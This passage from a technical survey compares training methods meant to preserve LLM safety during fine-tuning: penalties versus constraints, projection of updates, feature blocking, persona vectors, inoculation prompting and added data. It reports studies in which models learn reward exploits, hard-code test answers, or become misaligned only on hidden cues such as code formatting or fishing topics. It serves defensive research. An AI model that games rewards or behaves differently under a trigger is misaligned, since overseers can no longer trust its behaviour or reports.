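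*A developer can also easily relax a requirement unnoticed if it is enforced by a penalty.* Lowering the penalty's coefficient looks like tuning a setting, even if the model now gives a few more unsafe answers in exchange for being more helpful. If the developer instead raises a stated limit on unsafe answers from zero to 1%, anyone who reviews the training can see the change.

### When multipliers don't settle

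The strongest practical objection is that a multiplier may never converge. In the running example with the limit w ≤ 2.5, the weight could rest at 2.5 with μ = 0.375, which balances the slope of the loss. But the loss curves downwards there (its second derivative is −0.25), so a small deviation grows, and the weight and the multiplier oscillate around these values with growing amplitude. If the multiplier changes slowly enough, an oscillation carries the weight over the ridge and the run ends at 1, which is a good result but is due to the instability rather than the constraint.

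Plain multiplier updates fail on the cosine problem for the same reason. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them with a PI controller, which responds to the latest change in the violation as well as its accumulated total. With enough damping, training found the correct answer at every limit they tried. But damping adds settings the developer has to tune, which weakens the argument that constraints are easier to tune than penalties.

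*Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) describes older experiments on image segmentation and human pose estimation in which simple penalties gave better results than Lagrangian training. Those penalties applied only when a constraint was violated, a type that Ramirez and colleagues exclude from their criticism. But once a constraint is satisfied, its penalty has no gradient, so training can violate it again while fixing another. Kervadec and colleagues instead used a penalty that starts to rise before the model reaches a limit, and they report better accuracy and stability than with earlier methods.

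A set of limits may also be impossible to meet. With the loss ½(w − 3)², a training loss of at most 0.1 requires w to be at least about 2.55, so no weight can also satisfy w ≤ 2. The multipliers then grow without bound. Ramirez and colleagues regard this growth as a useful warning, since training with a fixed penalty would settle on a compromise without revealing the conflict.

Even when some weights satisfy the limit, there is no general guarantee that training a deep network will find them. The program also has to estimate R from small batches, which makes the multiplier fluctuate. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. Penalties share this problem, but it matters more for constraints, because people may mistake a limit that held in training for a guarantee about the deployed model.

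### Weight decay as a constraint

The line between a penalty and a constraint is thin, and the choice of optimiser can move a method across it. The optimiser Lion uses only the sign of each entry in its running average of gradients. With weight decay, its update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηs

where every entry of s is +1 or −1. By the argument used earlier for gradients of limited size, each weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ. Together these limits form a box.

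Decay has little effect on where training settles within the box. A weight can settle only where the gradient step and the decay cancel. This happens either at the edge of the box, where reducing the loss would still move the weight outwards, or at a point where the gradient changes sign, so that the steps alternate and their average offsets the decay. These are also the conditions for a minimum of the training loss when no weight may exceed 1/λ in size.

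The running example shows the difference, assuming small steps and exact gradients. With λ = 0.1, decay under ordinary gradient descent shifted both the ridge and the bad minimum. With sign updates, the ridge and the bad minimum stay at 2 and 3, because the walls are at ±10. With λ = 0.4, the wall is at 2.5, and a run from 2.2 stops at the wall, as it did with projection. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the wall is between 1 and 2, so every run ends at the good solution, which stays at exactly 1 instead of shifting towards zero.

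Xie and Li found a similar limit for AdamW, which divides a running average of gradients by their typical size, giving a smoothed version of the sign. Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, changes the update matrix so that all its singular values are close to 1. By the same argument, the limit then applies to the weight matrix's largest singular value, its spectral norm, which is held to about 1/λ times any scale factor that the program applies to the updates. This limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

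Describing weight decay as a constraint is most accurate for runs that settle and have little noise. When gradients are noisy, their sign is sometimes wrong, and the average of s varies smoothly with the gradient. Decay then acts like a penalty again, shifting the point where training settles. At common settings, the bounds are also far larger than the typical weight, as the earlier calculation for AdamW showed, so they exclude only solutions with unusually large weights.

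### Limits on cost in reinforcement learning

Constraints on behaviour can be more precise. In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to keep training from raising any component of a combined reward past the point where that component stopped being useful. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced the same year, set a limit on harmfulness during training on human feedback. Ramirez and colleagues cite it as evidence that the Lagrangian approach works at scale.

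In the earlier example, an exploit rose to 95.7% of answers under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. If the exploit has a cost of 1 and the average cost is limited to 0.01, the reward becomes r − μc. The multiplier μ settles at about 0.77, where the exploit makes up exactly 1% of answers. Raising β to 0.43 would reduce the exploit by the same amount, but it would also hold back every useful change.

The advantage depends on a cost model that detects the exploit. If the model assigns no cost to an unfamiliar exploit, the multiplier has no effect on that exploit, however large the multiplier grows. The cost model is another proxy, and training can exploit its errors as well.

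### Limits on the first words

Another approach limits what fine-tuning can change. A refusal usually reveals itself in its first few words, so Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to restrict changes to the first tokens of an answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested how such protection holds up during long fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful answers or on database code, and measured how often it then complied with malicious requests, in per cent:

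| Training data | Protection | Start | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | None | 1.5 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | First tokens | 1.5 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 |
| Code | None | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Code | First tokens | 1.5 | 10.8 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

The protection slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues implemented it as a loss term with a fixed weight, so training could still reduce safety if that lowered the total loss. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a true constraint on the first tokens would achieve.

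The loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning can reverse as training continues. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for five epochs on harmless tasks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, and both 8B models ended about where they had started. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with single letters, and the judge model labelled many of these answers unsafe. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a loss of coherence.

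### Staying inside the safety basin

Other methods restrict the weights directly. ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2024) found that language models tolerate random changes to their weights up to a certain size, beyond which safety drops sharply. They call the tolerant zone a safety basin. (As with the basins that Chen and colleagues measured, the term refers to unchanged behaviour, not to where training leads.)

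Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found that the zone's width depends on direction. They took the difference between the weights of a safety-trained chat model and those of its base model, and called it the alignment direction. Llama-2-7B tolerated a change 13 times as large along this direction as along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. For Qwen-2 and Gemma-2, the ratios were 44 and 67. AsFT therefore adds the term

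λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

to the loss, where ΔW is the change in the weights and C⊥ removes the part of it that lies along the alignment direction. Although Yang and colleagues speak of constraining updates, this is a penalty, with λ fixed at 1.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. On average, the share of unsafe answers to malicious requests fell from 35.5% to 6.9%, while task accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. The worst case was school mathematics, where 14.4% of answers were still unsafe, down from 56%. Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto an alignment subspace after training, left 14.5% unsafe on average. Values of λ between 0.1 and 10 all worked, and accuracy fell only above 10.

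It is less clear that the alignment direction is responsible for the improvement. Almost any update is nearly perpendicular to any given direction in a space with billions of dimensions. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.0085 between random updates and the alignment direction, which means that more than 99.99% of a random update's squared length is perpendicular to that direction. If C⊥ removes only this one direction, AsFT penalises practically all movement, much as L2-SP does. Penalising movement *along* the alignment direction did not reduce harmful answers at any strength, which is consistent with this reading because such a penalty leaves nearly every direction free. A comparison with plain L2-SP could settle the question, but the paper does not include one.

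### Protected directions over a whole run

A stricter method deletes from every update the part that lies in safety-relevant directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such protection fails over time. Suppose that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, and that the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss at first has no component in them. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

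−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term can point into the sensitive directions even though the first does not. The movement there grows with t², and since damage grows with the square of the movement, it grows with t⁴.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let u carry the new skill and v carry safety, with both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be

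½(u − 1)² + ½v² − ½uv

The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only u. As u grows, the last term makes v increase too. Early in the run v is about t²/4, and the run ends at u = 1.33 and v = 0.67.

This calculation and the theorem of Springer and colleagues both describe unprotected training. If the program removes the v component from every step, v stays at 0 and u settles at 1. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss cannot push the weights in a direction that the program removes from every step.

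Blocking the sensitive direction can fail if that direction changes. Let the harm to safety be 50(v − 0.1u²)². At the start, only movement in v does any damage. With a perfect block holding v at 0, the harm is still 0.03 at u = 0.5 and 0.5 at u = 1, so it again grows with the fourth power of the distance. Springer and colleagues say that a projection has to track the sensitive directions as they move. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers some evidence that they do move. It reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety intact but concentrates the sensitivity in late layers, where the fine-tuning disrupts the link between that representation and refusals.

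The proof by Springer and colleagues also has a gap. It subtracts an error of order t³ from a gain of order t⁴. For small t the error can be larger than the gain, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the cubic term is small. The example shows that growth with t⁴ is possible, but the theorem does not prove that it is inevitable.

They also did not test any projection method over a full run. Their experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. The overlap between the update and these directions mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones after full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The damage from harmless data also varied widely. Full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, whereas Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the same problems with LoRA, stayed at 1.1.

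Zhang and colleagues recompute the protected directions during training. At each step, their method calculates the gradient of a safety loss from a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the fine-tuning step would increase that loss, the method removes the step's components along the main directions of the safety gradient. A step at right angles to the safety gradient can still raise the safety loss through curvature, but by no more than

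½Sη²‖g‖²

where S is the largest curvature of the safety loss and g is the fine-tuning gradient after the projection. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound on the total damage over the same distance. The bound holds only approximately in practice, because the method removes only the main directions. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared size.

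After five epochs of training on the harmful answers, Llama complied with 1.9% of malicious requests, compared with 95.5% without protection and 1.5% before training. When the researchers trained it on mathematics instead, it scored 84.7%, compared with 84.9% without protection. They also report that the method withstands longer fine-tuning. This is good evidence that tracking the directions works for refusals. It is less clear whether one refusal could also protect against the subtler changes in emergent misalignment, because a model can keep refusing malicious requests and still give bad advice.

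A constraint can avoid the problem of moving directions by fixing the model's responses to particular prompts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) collects the inputs X that a layer receives when the model reads harmful prompts, and restricts the layer's change ΔW so that

ΔW X = 0

The layer then gives the same output on those inputs as before, however large ΔW becomes, so curvature doesn't matter. If every trained layer satisfies this condition exactly, the next layer also receives unchanged inputs, so the model's response to those prompts cannot change during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a similar projection and reports few harmful answers even when up to 20% of the training data is unsafe.

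However, each added prompt can remove directions in which the layer may learn. With enough varied prompts, the inputs could span the whole space and leave no room for training, so a practical method has to ignore the inputs' weaker directions and give up some of the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the collected prompts' inputs to the layer and combinations of those inputs. Emergent misalignment appears on ordinary questions far from the training data, and a developer collecting harmful prompts would have no reason to include such questions.

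## Acting on the unwanted behaviour directly

A developer who knows what the unwanted behaviour looks like can target it without restricting other changes. The target may be a set of features inside the model, a prompt that brings out the behaviour, or a set of answers to which a misaligned model would assign low probability. All these methods have to overcome the advantage that broad misalignment has over narrow misalignment, described earlier, which *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* measured.

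### Finding the features that cause misalignment

BLOCK-EM, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to cut emergent misalignment by 93%, penalises 20 features in one layer of the model. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature k has an activation z_k, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a direction d_k in the layer's activation space. Even the smallest autoencoder in the study has more than 60,000 features, too many to test each one thoroughly, so the search has three stages.

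In the first stage, the researchers made a misaligned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on bad financial advice. They ran the copy and the original on 44 prompts and calculated how far each feature in layer 20 (of 32) had shifted:

Δ_k = average z_k in the misaligned copy − average z_k in the original

They kept the features with the largest rises and the largest falls. A shift may only accompany misalignment without causing it, so the second stage tests each candidate by steering, which means changing the activations h while the model runs:

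h ← h + αd_k

If a rise in the feature causes misalignment, adding its direction should make the original model misaligned, and subtracting it should realign the misaligned copy. For features that fell, the signs are reversed. The researchers kept features that passed both tests. In the third stage, they varied α and ranked the features by the strongest effect each could produce while keeping the share of incoherent answers within a limit, such as 10%.

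The steering tests were necessary, because penalising random features, or those chosen just for having the largest shifts, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

### A penalty on movement in one direction

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same examples and supplies a reference activation z_k⁰ for each selected feature. The penalty, averaged over the words of the training answers, is

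R(w) = Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)²

where the first sum covers features that rise with misalignment and the second covers features that fall. If a feature of the first kind has a reference activation of 2, a rise to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty and a fall to 1 adds nothing. The coefficient λ can make even small movements expensive. With λ = 13,000, a rise of 0.01 in one feature on every word adds 1.3 to the loss.

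On the financial data, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned without the penalty, 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000. At λ = 100,000, however, 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of that incoherence seems to come from the layers above the penalised one, which the penalty cannot constrain. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

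The 93% figure comes from a harder test, in which the researchers reused the features from the financial model while fine-tuning on six other kinds of harmful data, including bad health advice and vulnerable code. With λ = 13,000, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points on average, and success at the narrow harmful task fell by a relative 4.14%. A developer may therefore be able to find the features once and reuse them when fine-tuning on data that nobody has inspected. However, one of the two judge models that scored the answers had also helped select the features.

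Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, inoculation prompting, preventive steering and steering after training, each at several strengths. For a similar reduction in misalignment, BLOCK-EM kept more of the narrow behaviour than any of the other methods. The KL penalty was very unlikely to do best on this measure, since it had already suppressed narrow misbehaviour in the tests by Kaczér and colleagues. The comparison does not cover harmless tasks.

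### Other routes to the same behaviour

All these results come from one pass over the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let u be the strength of the penalised feature and v that of another feature with a tenth of the effect on behaviour. The harmful data call for a total effect of 1, so the loss with the penalty is

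½(u + 0.1v − 1)² + (λ/2)u²

Both weights start at 0, and η = 0.01. Without the penalty, the model is halfway to the harmful behaviour after about 70 steps, almost entirely through u. With λ = 9, u soon stalls near 0.1, but v keeps growing because increasing it still improves the fit to the data. The model gets halfway after about 6,500 steps and eventually reaches u = 0 and v = 10, where it shows the full harmful behaviour and the penalty is zero. Raising λ to 99 only postpones the halfway point to about 6,900 steps.

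Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of misalignment in Llama. The first is that the features changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. They think this is unlikely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, though they call that a lightweight check. The second is that the layers above layer 20 learned to produce misaligned answers by themselves. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen, so its return does not depend on changes there.

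The remaining explanation is that the first 20 layers came to use other features, as in the example with u and v, and the evidence mostly supports it. When the researchers replaced the trained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's for every word generated, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal must already be present at that layer. A second search found new features in layer 20 that could steer the model's behaviour. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment lower over several passes, which suggests that developers would have to repeat the search during long runs.

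Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction from the activations during training instead of charging for it. With d a direction of length 1,

h ← h − (h · d)d

Strengthening the concept at that layer then does not lower the training loss, because the projection deletes whatever the earlier layers add along d. After training, the developer switches the projection off. The projection has no coefficient to tune, but it also removes harmless uses of the concept during training. The methods also differ in how they choose their target. Ustaomeroglu and Qu contrast their automatic causal search with approaches that specify concepts in advance or constrain a broad subspace. In the two-weight example, ablating u has the same effect as an infinite λ, and the model still gets halfway by way of v after about 6,900 steps.

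### Supplying the trait during training

Preventive steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, seems to do the opposite of what a developer wants: it adds the bad trait to the model during training. Suppose the training data call for a trait of strength 1, the model's own weights supply strength s, and the developer adds α from outside. The loss is

½(s + α − 1)²

and s settles at 1 − α. Without help, the model has to learn the whole trait. With α = 1 the data already fit, so there is no pressure on s, and with α = 2 training pushes s to −1, away from the trait. The developer then removes the addition and keeps the model with the lower s.

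The addition is a "persona vector". To compute one for malice, Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one meant to elicit evil behaviour and the other helpful behaviour. They kept the questions where both prompts had the intended effect, averaged the activations over each answer, and took the mean difference between the evil and helpful answers. This took less than an hour on one graphics processor for the models they tested.

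Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to show the unwanted trait during training. Two teams developed it at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They placed an instruction to speak Spanish before every training example and left it out afterwards. The resulting model replied in English but still often used capitals.

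This effect may follow from the loss function. If the model gives a training answer probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the answer's log-odds has size 1 − p. For an unexpected answer with p = 0.01, the slope is 0.99. If the prompt raises p to 0.9, the slope is only 0.1, so training changes the model about a tenth as much. Tan and colleagues explain the effect the same way, saying that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure for a general change.

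Their experiments mostly support this. A prompt protected a model trained on insecure code only if it described the behaviour, either as malice in general or as subtle errors in code. A similarly worded prompt that mentioned no errors did not help. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but telling it that it was Alice had a weaker effect.

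The other study, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), also tested the method on shortcuts and exploits. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which all reviews that mentioned the ambiance were positive and no others were. Describing the shortcut in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost on test data with the reverse pattern. In another experiment, the researchers trained a base version of Qwen 2 only on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four training prompts that asked for such programs, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before.

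The programming result doesn't fit the explanation well, because none of those prompts made the Qwen model hard-code answers before training. Elsewhere, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording can also matter. On a mathematics task, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of a prompt removed much of its effect. Wichers and colleagues warn that protection may weaken over longer training, and that a developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it.

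### Choosing which examples to add

Developers can also mix examples of good behaviour into the training data. If a misaligned model would fit these examples badly, becoming misaligned lowers the total loss by less than it would without them. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless questions and answers from WildGuardMix, a large, mostly synthetic dataset, and spread them evenly through the harmful data. They either picked examples at random or looked for those that best distinguish aligned from misaligned models.

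To find the second kind, they measured each answer's average loss per token under the original model, L_aligned, and under several misaligned models, L_misaligned. (The exponential of this loss is the answer's perplexity, which gives the method its name, selection by perplexity gap.) The score is

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where the constant ε keeps answers with an accidentally tiny loss from dominating. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 scores 0.25. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset that the added examples were meant to counteract, because a company would not know its customers' data in advance.

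Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with requests that aligned models decline. Adding these refusals made the trained model less coherent on ordinary questions, so the researchers filtered out answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning.

### Results on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues tested all these methods except feature blocking and ablation on the same four datasets as the KL penalty. The table gives misaligned answers in per cent for the 7B model, with α = 5 for the persona vector and 5% extra examples for the two kinds of added data:

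| Training data | Questions | No defence | Persona vector | Inoculation | Random data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | General | 4.01 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Code | Same field | 51.60 | 51.28 | 53.17 | 51.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | General | 25.29 | 1.00 | 16.46 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| Legal | Same field | 22.73 | 3.93 | 18.07 | 21.20 | 21.73 |
| Medical | General | 19.75 | 0.17 | 9.75 | 4.42 | 1.48 |
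| Medical | Same field | 51.73 | 29.67 | 52.47 | 52.00 | 52.35 |
| Security | General | 26.25 | 1.75 | 17.88 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Security | Same field | 16.83 | 6.17 | 14.67 | 17.23 | 18.23 |

The persona vector removed 96.6% of the general misalignment on average and selected data removed 94.3%, but these figures come from single runs, so the difference means little. The persona vector also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour on the three advice datasets, whereas selected data left it intact. However, models trained with the persona vector gave incoherent answers to general questions 2 to 6% of the time, compared with 11 to 15% for selected data. Adding random examples removed about 87% of the general misalignment, so most of the benefit of added data did not depend on the selection.

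Inoculation removed only about 42%, although it worked well in the 32B model and Tan and colleagues had found it highly effective in GPT-4.1. Based on the correlations that Wichers and colleagues measured, the reason may be that a small model does not become very malicious when a prompt tells it to, so the prompt makes the harmful answers only slightly less surprising. Kaczér and colleagues did not test this, and a more specific prompt might have worked better.

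Persona vectors failed in reinforcement learning. In the school mathematics test described earlier, ordinary training raised the 3B model's accuracy from 66.33% to 90.66%. With the vector at α = 1, accuracy ended at 66.00%, and at α = 5, the setting that worked so well above, it fell to 38.33%. Accuracy still reached 91.00% with an inoculation prompt and 91.30% with added data. A plausible but untested explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so a vector that disrupts them also degrades the text it learns from. Fine-tuning on fixed answers avoids this problem, since the vector does not change the training text. Because the task was harmless, the test measured only how much the defences impaired learning. It remains open whether they would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

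### Why added data failed in another study

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about added data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice mixed with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these good examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight in the loss improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better trade-off.

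The number of examples cannot explain the conflict, because 5% of the 5,400 examples that Kaczér and colleagues used is only about 270. Quality and variety probably matter more. The post's 300 examples included only 221 distinct ones, and they came from a preference dataset, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors acknowledged that some preferred answers were not well aligned, which could explain why the mixture made alignment slightly worse. Alignment improved when Azarbal and colleagues switched to a more diverse safety dataset.

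They also showed in a small experiment that variety matters. They taught Gemma 2B to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on a trigger word, then taught it a different rule only for words describing positive emotions. The model forgot the old rule for every other category. Adding examples with a single word from another category usually restored the old rule for that word and little else. When the added examples used five words from one category, accuracy also began to recover in categories the examples did not cover.

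Another possible explanation is that the good answers did not come from the model itself. A reader of the post suggested that training on the original model's own answers should act like a KL penalty. The average loss on such answers is

E[−log π(y)] = KL(π₀‖π) + H(π₀)

where y is an answer from the original model π₀, and H(π₀) is the entropy of its answers, which training can't change. Minimising this loss therefore minimises the KL divergence, while answers from elsewhere also pull the model towards somebody else's style. But the origin of the answers made little difference to Kaczér and colleagues. When they replaced the random examples' answers with the original model's own, the average reduction was about 88%, compared with 87% before. A few hundred sampled answers also say much less about π₀ than its full distribution at every word, which is what a KL penalty uses.

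The two studies also used different cutoffs for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted answers with an alignment score below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cutoff of 30. If added data raised an answer's score from 20 to 60, only Kaczér and colleagues would count it as an improvement. Some of the conflict between the results may therefore come from different standards for how much improvement is enough.

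*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated the disagreement over added data in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. No single property of the added examples explained it. Much of it came from the short standard test questions, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment. The study also found a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of examples will work. Rewriting harmless examples to fall in this region greatly reduced misalignment in both models. On present evidence, poor and repetitive examples are the most likely reason for the failure in Qwen3-8B, and the choice of test probably made the gap between the studies look larger.

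### Misalignment that needs a cue

Added data and inoculation may also teach a model when to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, 25.0% of answers were misaligned. The rate was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates.

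The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

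Training on a mixture of harmful and good answers favours learning this distinction, because a model that tells the two parts of the data apart has a lower loss than one that behaves the same way everywhere. The tests by Kaczér and colleagues do not show whether their models learned such a condition. The added data left the narrow misbehaviour intact, as intended, but a question that merely resembles the training data might bring out worse behaviour than bad legal advice.

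Inoculation creates a similar risk, because the prompt itself can become the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, this kept the model from taking on the persona in ordinary use. When they put the instruction back, the model nearly always gave its name as "Hitler". Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought out the persona in a substantial share of answers.

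In the experiments with educational code, a harmless explanation also prevented emergent misalignment only under some conditions. GPT-4.1 models trained on this code behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

Some changes to the training data reduce the misalignment that an inoculation prompt can later trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. Repeating the prompt after training led to 11.6% misaligned answers when the model had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Similar prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports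 that adding self-report examples, in which the model describes itself, worked better than adding ordinary harmless examples. Combined with inoculation, the self-report examples also made misalignment less likely to spread from the inoculation prompt to related prompts.

### The choice of optimiser

The choice of optimiser might also affect misalignment, since different optimisers can reach different solutions on the same data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that a model pretrained with Adam performs worse if it is simply switched to Muon for fine-tuning. The switch disrupts what the model learned earlier, and stronger updates disrupt it more. LoRA, which limits the updates, narrowed the gap between the two optimisers on language and vision tasks. If emergent misalignment is partly a form of forgetting, switching to a poorly matched optimiser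 could make it worse.

We cannot tell from the mathematics of the updates whether Muon would favour the narrow task over the broad misalignment. Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while Muon moves them about equally far along both. Compared with plain gradient descent, Muon would therefore learn relatively more of the task if the first direction carries the misalignment and the second the task, and relatively more of the misalignment if the directions are reversed.

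A fair experiment would have to compare optimisers at the same training loss, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the loss fell. An optimiser that appears to prevent misalignment may therefore just have learned less from the harmful data.

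## Bad solutions that the training loss cannot detect

Methods that target an unwanted behaviour need some sign of it, such as a feature inside the model or a prompt that brings it out. In the hardest case there is no sign, and two models give the same outputs on every training and test input and differ only on inputs the developer has never tried.

### Two cues that always agree

A model with two weights shows what each method can still do. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the intended cue and x₂ an accidental one. In all the training and test data the two cues have the same value. If that value is 1 and the correct output is also 1, the loss is

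½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the intended cue, and (0, 1) uses only the accidental one. These solutions give different outputs when the cues disagree, such as when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The correct output is still 1, but the model gives D = w₁ − w₂.

Both weights have the same gradient, so each step changes them equally and leaves D unchanged. With η = 0.1, a run from (0.6, 0) comes close to (0.8, 0.2) within 20 steps, and a run from (0, 0.6) comes close to (0.2, 0.8). D is 0.6 throughout the first run and −0.6 throughout the second. Early stopping cannot help, because every checkpoint in a run has the same D. Both final models satisfy any limit on errors in the available data. A KL penalty computed on the training inputs is also the same for both, since it depends only on w₁ + w₂. A penalty on distance from a trusted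 model's weights pulls D towards that model's value, whether good or bad, but here training never moves D from its starting value. A penalty on w₂ alone would work if the developer knew which cue was accidental.

Weight decay does change D, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. With λ = 0.01, D shrinks from 0.6 to 0.22 after 1,000 steps. Both runs eventually end with two weights of about 0.5, which improves the bad model but makes the good one worse.

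If the accidental cue is twice as strong as the intended one, the perfect fit with the smallest norm is (0.2, 0.4), and the accidental cue supplies 80% of the output. Decay favours solutions with smaller norms, as in the earlier comparison, so even a run that starts at (1, 0) ends near this fit and outputs about −0.6 when the cues disagree.

### Free energy

Bayesian statistics offers another way to compare solutions that fit equally well. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to e^(−nL(w)) φ(w), where L is the average loss per example, measured as a negative log-probability. The free energy of a region U of parameter space is

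F(U) = −log ∫_U e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

so a region with a lower free energy holds more of the probability. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many weight settings can compute the same function, gives an approximation for large n:

F(U) ≈ nL(w\*) + κ log n

Here w\* is the best point in U, and κ is the learning coefficient. As *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains, κ describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε decreases. For a single weight w with loss w², the weights with loss below ε span a width of 2ε^(1/2), so κ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so κ is ¼. The full formula also has a term in log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

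The prior affects that remainder. Its density φ hardly varies close to a solution w\*, so it contributes about −log φ(w\*), which does not depend on n. A Gaussian prior proportional to e^(−(a/2)‖w‖²) corresponds to a penalty on the squared norm and contributes (a/2)‖w\*‖², plus a constant.

Suppose two solutions have the same loss and squared norms of 100 and 140. With a = 0.1, the prior favours the smaller one by 2 units of free energy, or odds of about 7 to 1. If the larger one's learning coefficient κ is lower by 2, the term κ log n favours it by 13.8 units at n = 1,000. If we ignore the other terms, the larger solution is then about 135,000 times as probable, and this ratio grows with more data.

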